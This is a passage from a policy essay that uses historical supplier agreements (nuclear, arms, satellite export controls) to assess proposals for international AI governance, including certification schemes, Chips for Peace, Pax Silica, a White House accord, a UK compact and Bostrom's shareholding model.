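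The negotiators made progress on general principles, such as not selling certain types of weapon, but failed when they tried to apply the principles to particular regions. The United States proposed starting with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, while the Soviet Union also wanted to discuss the Persian Gulf and East Asia. Iran, then under the Shah, was one of America's largest customers, and the United States was about to establish full relations with China. The White House told its delegation not to discuss either region. The round in Mexico City ended without agreement, and the two sides did not meet again.

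The superpowers could cooperate on reactors while competing over nearly everything else because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons to almost anyone. Neither was as afraid of its own allies having fighter jets, and each wanted to limit sales in the regions where the other sold more.

### Satellites without American parts

Strict rules can also encourage competitors to do without a supplier. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and investigators later accused American companies of giving China useful technical advice after launch failures. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons from 1999. Any foreign satellite with a listed American part then needed US permission to launch, and the United States would not allow launches in China.

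A French-Italian manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite it advertised as free of such parts. China launched the first one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007, and several others followed. According to industry figures, the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from about 60 per cent before the change to about 40 per cent afterwards. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because European companies were improving and demand varied widely from year to year.

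The satellites were not as free of American export controls as advertised. An American component maker admitted in 2013 that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences, and some had ended up in these satellites. Thales stopped offering them. By then Congress had allowed the president to return most commercial satellites to the ordinary export rules, though not for exports to China.

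The American condition failed because the United States tightened it alone. Its European allies had no similar rule, and one capable manufacturer was enough to give customers an alternative. But that manufacturer took years to offer one, and China still had to rely on a foreign company.

### Why some agreements lasted

Supplier agreements worked best when there were few suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group started with seven countries, which together covered most of the market for sensitive nuclear technology. Nearly all of today's frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so in principle two governments could agree on terms for most of the market. The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated in a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

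A shared threat is harder to find. CoCom's members had a common enemy, but a similar agreement to keep AI from China would exclude China. The nuclear group is the better model for safety conditions, because its two leading members were enemies but both feared the spread of nuclear technology. Washington and Beijing might both fear terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, or an AI system that nobody can control. They are less likely to agree on military uses, because there each mostly fears the other.

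Members also need to notice when someone breaks the rules. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and take years to build, but the Toshiba sale stayed hidden for several years even though the machines were enormous. A government that quietly lets a developer skip a safety test would be much harder to catch. Location checks on chips can help enforce a security condition but not a rule about testing. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors inside companies, or staff who can safely report what they see.

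Finally, anyone who breaks the agreement has to lose more than they gain. Canada's threat to withhold its reactors worked because South Korea wanted them, and the Toshiba penalties hurt because the company sold so much in America. But as the Saudi deal shows, there may be nobody who can impose such a loss on the strongest member.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is the proposal that deals most directly with that cost. It would create an international organisation that sets minimum safety standards and checks whether each country's regulator enforces them. Countries that pass would ban imports of products made with AI from countries that fail, and could refuse to sell them chips. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits governments' oversight of airlines instead of the airlines themselves.

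Audits of national regulators make breaches somewhat easier to detect, because an inspector can ask for a country's laws, test reports and staff lists without examining every model. However, a regulator could still produce convincing paperwork for tests that the developers it oversees had failed.

The size of the penalty depends on which countries join. Suppose a country's developers would save $5 billion a year without safety rules, and the country earns a 25 per cent profit on $40 billion of AI exports a year. If certified countries buy 60 per cent of those exports, losing their markets would cost it $6 billion a year, so it should keep the rules. If they buy only 40 per cent, it would lose $4 billion and do better by leaving. The scheme therefore needs the largest markets from the start, and it would be hard to use against the United States or China, because the other countries would miss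 their chips and products. It also leaves out military AI, because states would be unlikely to open their armed forces to outside audits.

### Offering access in return for safety

A softer approach is to reward countries that accept safety conditions. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that join them, and stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build a bomb.

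Atoms for Peace also shows the danger of giving states knowledge and equipment that cannot be taken back. India signed one of the first agreements under the programme and later used American reprocessing technology for its nuclear test. Giving a state a copy of a model's weights would repeat the mistake, so access on the developer's servers would be a safer reward.

A reward works only if it is better than what a country can get without conditions. Suppose access to American models is worth 50 to a country, the safety rules reduce that value by 15, and Chinese models with no such rules are worth 30. The country accepts the American offer because 35 is more than 30. If the Chinese models improve until they are worth 40, it declines. China has its own plans for sharing AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. An agreement with Beijing on minimum conditions would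 stop the United States and China from competing to offer laxer terms. Rewards can also encourage states to bluff, much as side payments between buyers would give states a reason to pose as buyers.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the existing group that looks most like CoCom. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among trusted partners. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026.

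The group has several features that made CoCom work. Its members include important suppliers, and most of them worry about depending on China. But the declaration is not binding, and it concerns supply chains and protecting technology rather than testing models. Members could add safety conditions later, for example by supplying the newest chips only to data centres whose developers accept independent tests. China's absence would limit the effect, because a customer that disliked the conditions could still ask for Chinese chips or models.

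Including the UAE and Qatar may help reduce diversion, since they would be agreeing to rules for chips in their own data centres. It also gives large buyers a say in the terms on which others sell to them, whereas CoCom never invited its customers to join.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

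The accord could reduce undercutting between American developers. The Pentagon or any other customer that wants a model without safety checks will have a harder time finding one when every major supplier has the same commitments. Auditors could also find breaches that outsiders can't see. But companies will hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start without knowing what to check.

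The commitments are weakest on enforcement, because a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. The government can apply pressure in other ways, as it did to Anthropic in June, but it has done so without published criteria. The accord also doesn't bind Chinese developers. If American companies came to believe that it was slowing them down, they could argue that they were falling behind, an argument that helped end earlier rules.

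### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. It would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

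These are safety conditions, unlike most of what governments have obtained in chip deals. The G20 also includes the United States and China, which are home to nearly every frontier developer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board. Rivals could also share the threat of losing control of AI, because a system that no one controls could harm the country that built it.

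It is uncertain whether governments will see it that way. Burnham's warning drew on Britain's AI Security Institute, which says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). That is a good reason for caution, but a government that thinks its rival will ignore the warning may still decide to go faster.

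The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or power to punish members. A compact could therefore become a statement that every country can sign without changing anything. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and competition between them continued. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

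Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This protects British companies from stricter rules than their competitors face. But it also means that Britain is asking other countries for commitments it hasn't yet put into its own law, and no country will legislate first if they all wait for the others.

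### Selling shares to rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests changing what states compete for. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). A single country might be allowed to own up to 20 per cent. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing unsafe products.

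Bostrom's shareholding proposal, like OpenAI's countries plan, would raise money from several rival powers. But the countries plan relied on each state's fear of being left out, whereas shareholders would all gain from the company's success. A state that owns part of the leading developer has less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom is not very confident in the idea and offers it as an option to compare with others, but he thinks it is more practical than a new international organisation because it relies on existing property law.

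Part-ownership may not reduce the pressure enough to stop countries racing. In the two-country race model described earlier, both countries race if the gap between winning and losing is more than about 55 per cent of the value of winning. Suppose the winner would normally take everything, but the loser owns 20 per cent of the winning company. The winner then gets 80 per cent of the total and the loser 20. The gap of 60 is 75 per cent of the winner's 80, so both still race. The loser would need a stake of about 31 per cent to change that. Shares also divide only the money, so dividends won't compensate the loser if the winner gets a decisive military advantage.

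Bostrom recognises that the host government might restrict sales of powerful AI for military reasons, and that rivals would fear this. His safeguards include treaties against seizing the company and data centres spread over several countries, so that foreign governments could seize them if the host broke its word. But a government that can seize a data centre may also be able to copy the models in it, as Aschenbrenner argued about the Gulf.

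Protecting shareholders can also conflict with enforcing safety. If a country accepts the responsible-AI framework, buys shares with extra votes and then ignores the framework, someone has to take those votes away. Its government could call this the kind of expropriation the model is meant to prevent. The company could reduce the problem by writing into its charter from the start that such shares lose their extra votes after a breach, and by letting an independent body decide when a breach has happened.

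### The case against a suppliers' cartel

An agreement that stops suppliers from undercutting each other also gives them more power over everyone else. In the earlier example of a deal worth 100, a rival offer worth 60 meant that a government could impose conditions that took away at most 40 of the deal's value. If suppliers and their governments agree to remove that offer, the limit rises to 100. They could use the extra 60 for safety, but they could also use it to demand higher prices, investment or political support, as governments have already done with chips. If only two governments control the most powerful AI, a bad decision by either affects the whole world.

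Poorer states would have the least say. India complained in the 1950s that nuclear safeguards were a way for the countries that had the technology to keep others down. It later got better treatment, largely because it had become important. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that reject full safeguards, after the United States pressed the other members to agree. A small country without India's market or weapons could not expect the same. Under a certification scheme, it might also fail to qualify because it can't afford a regulator with enough experts. Richer members could pay for training and let countries share a regulator, but the agreement would have to provide for this.

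Bostrom argues that open investment would at least be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership. He estimates that open investment would also spread the gains slightly more evenly, even though wealth is very unequally distributed. However, people who can't afford shares would still depend on governments and charities to buy shares for them.

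The agreed terms may be weak. An agreement that needs everyone's consent can be only as strict as its least willing member accepts, and large developers may favour rules that cost them little but are expensive for smaller competitors. If governments treat the common terms as the most they can ask, the agreement may keep a country from setting stricter ones. A minimum that leaves each country free to be stricter avoids this problem, though it leaves some room for competition.

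The last objection is that buyers who can't get acceptable terms will build their own systems, as Thales did with satellites and China is doing with chips. Outsiders may also help each other. Iran and North Korea got enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was not a member of the nuclear group. Common terms would still have some effect, because building an alternative has usually taken years and some countries have given up. South Korea abandoned its weapons ambitions around 1981, after finding that a laboratory could not produce enough material without the plant France had refused to sell.

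A country that wants AI today can download the weights of a Chinese model instead of waiting. If China stays outside the agreement, common terms can protect safety conditions only for abilities that downloadable models don't yet have.
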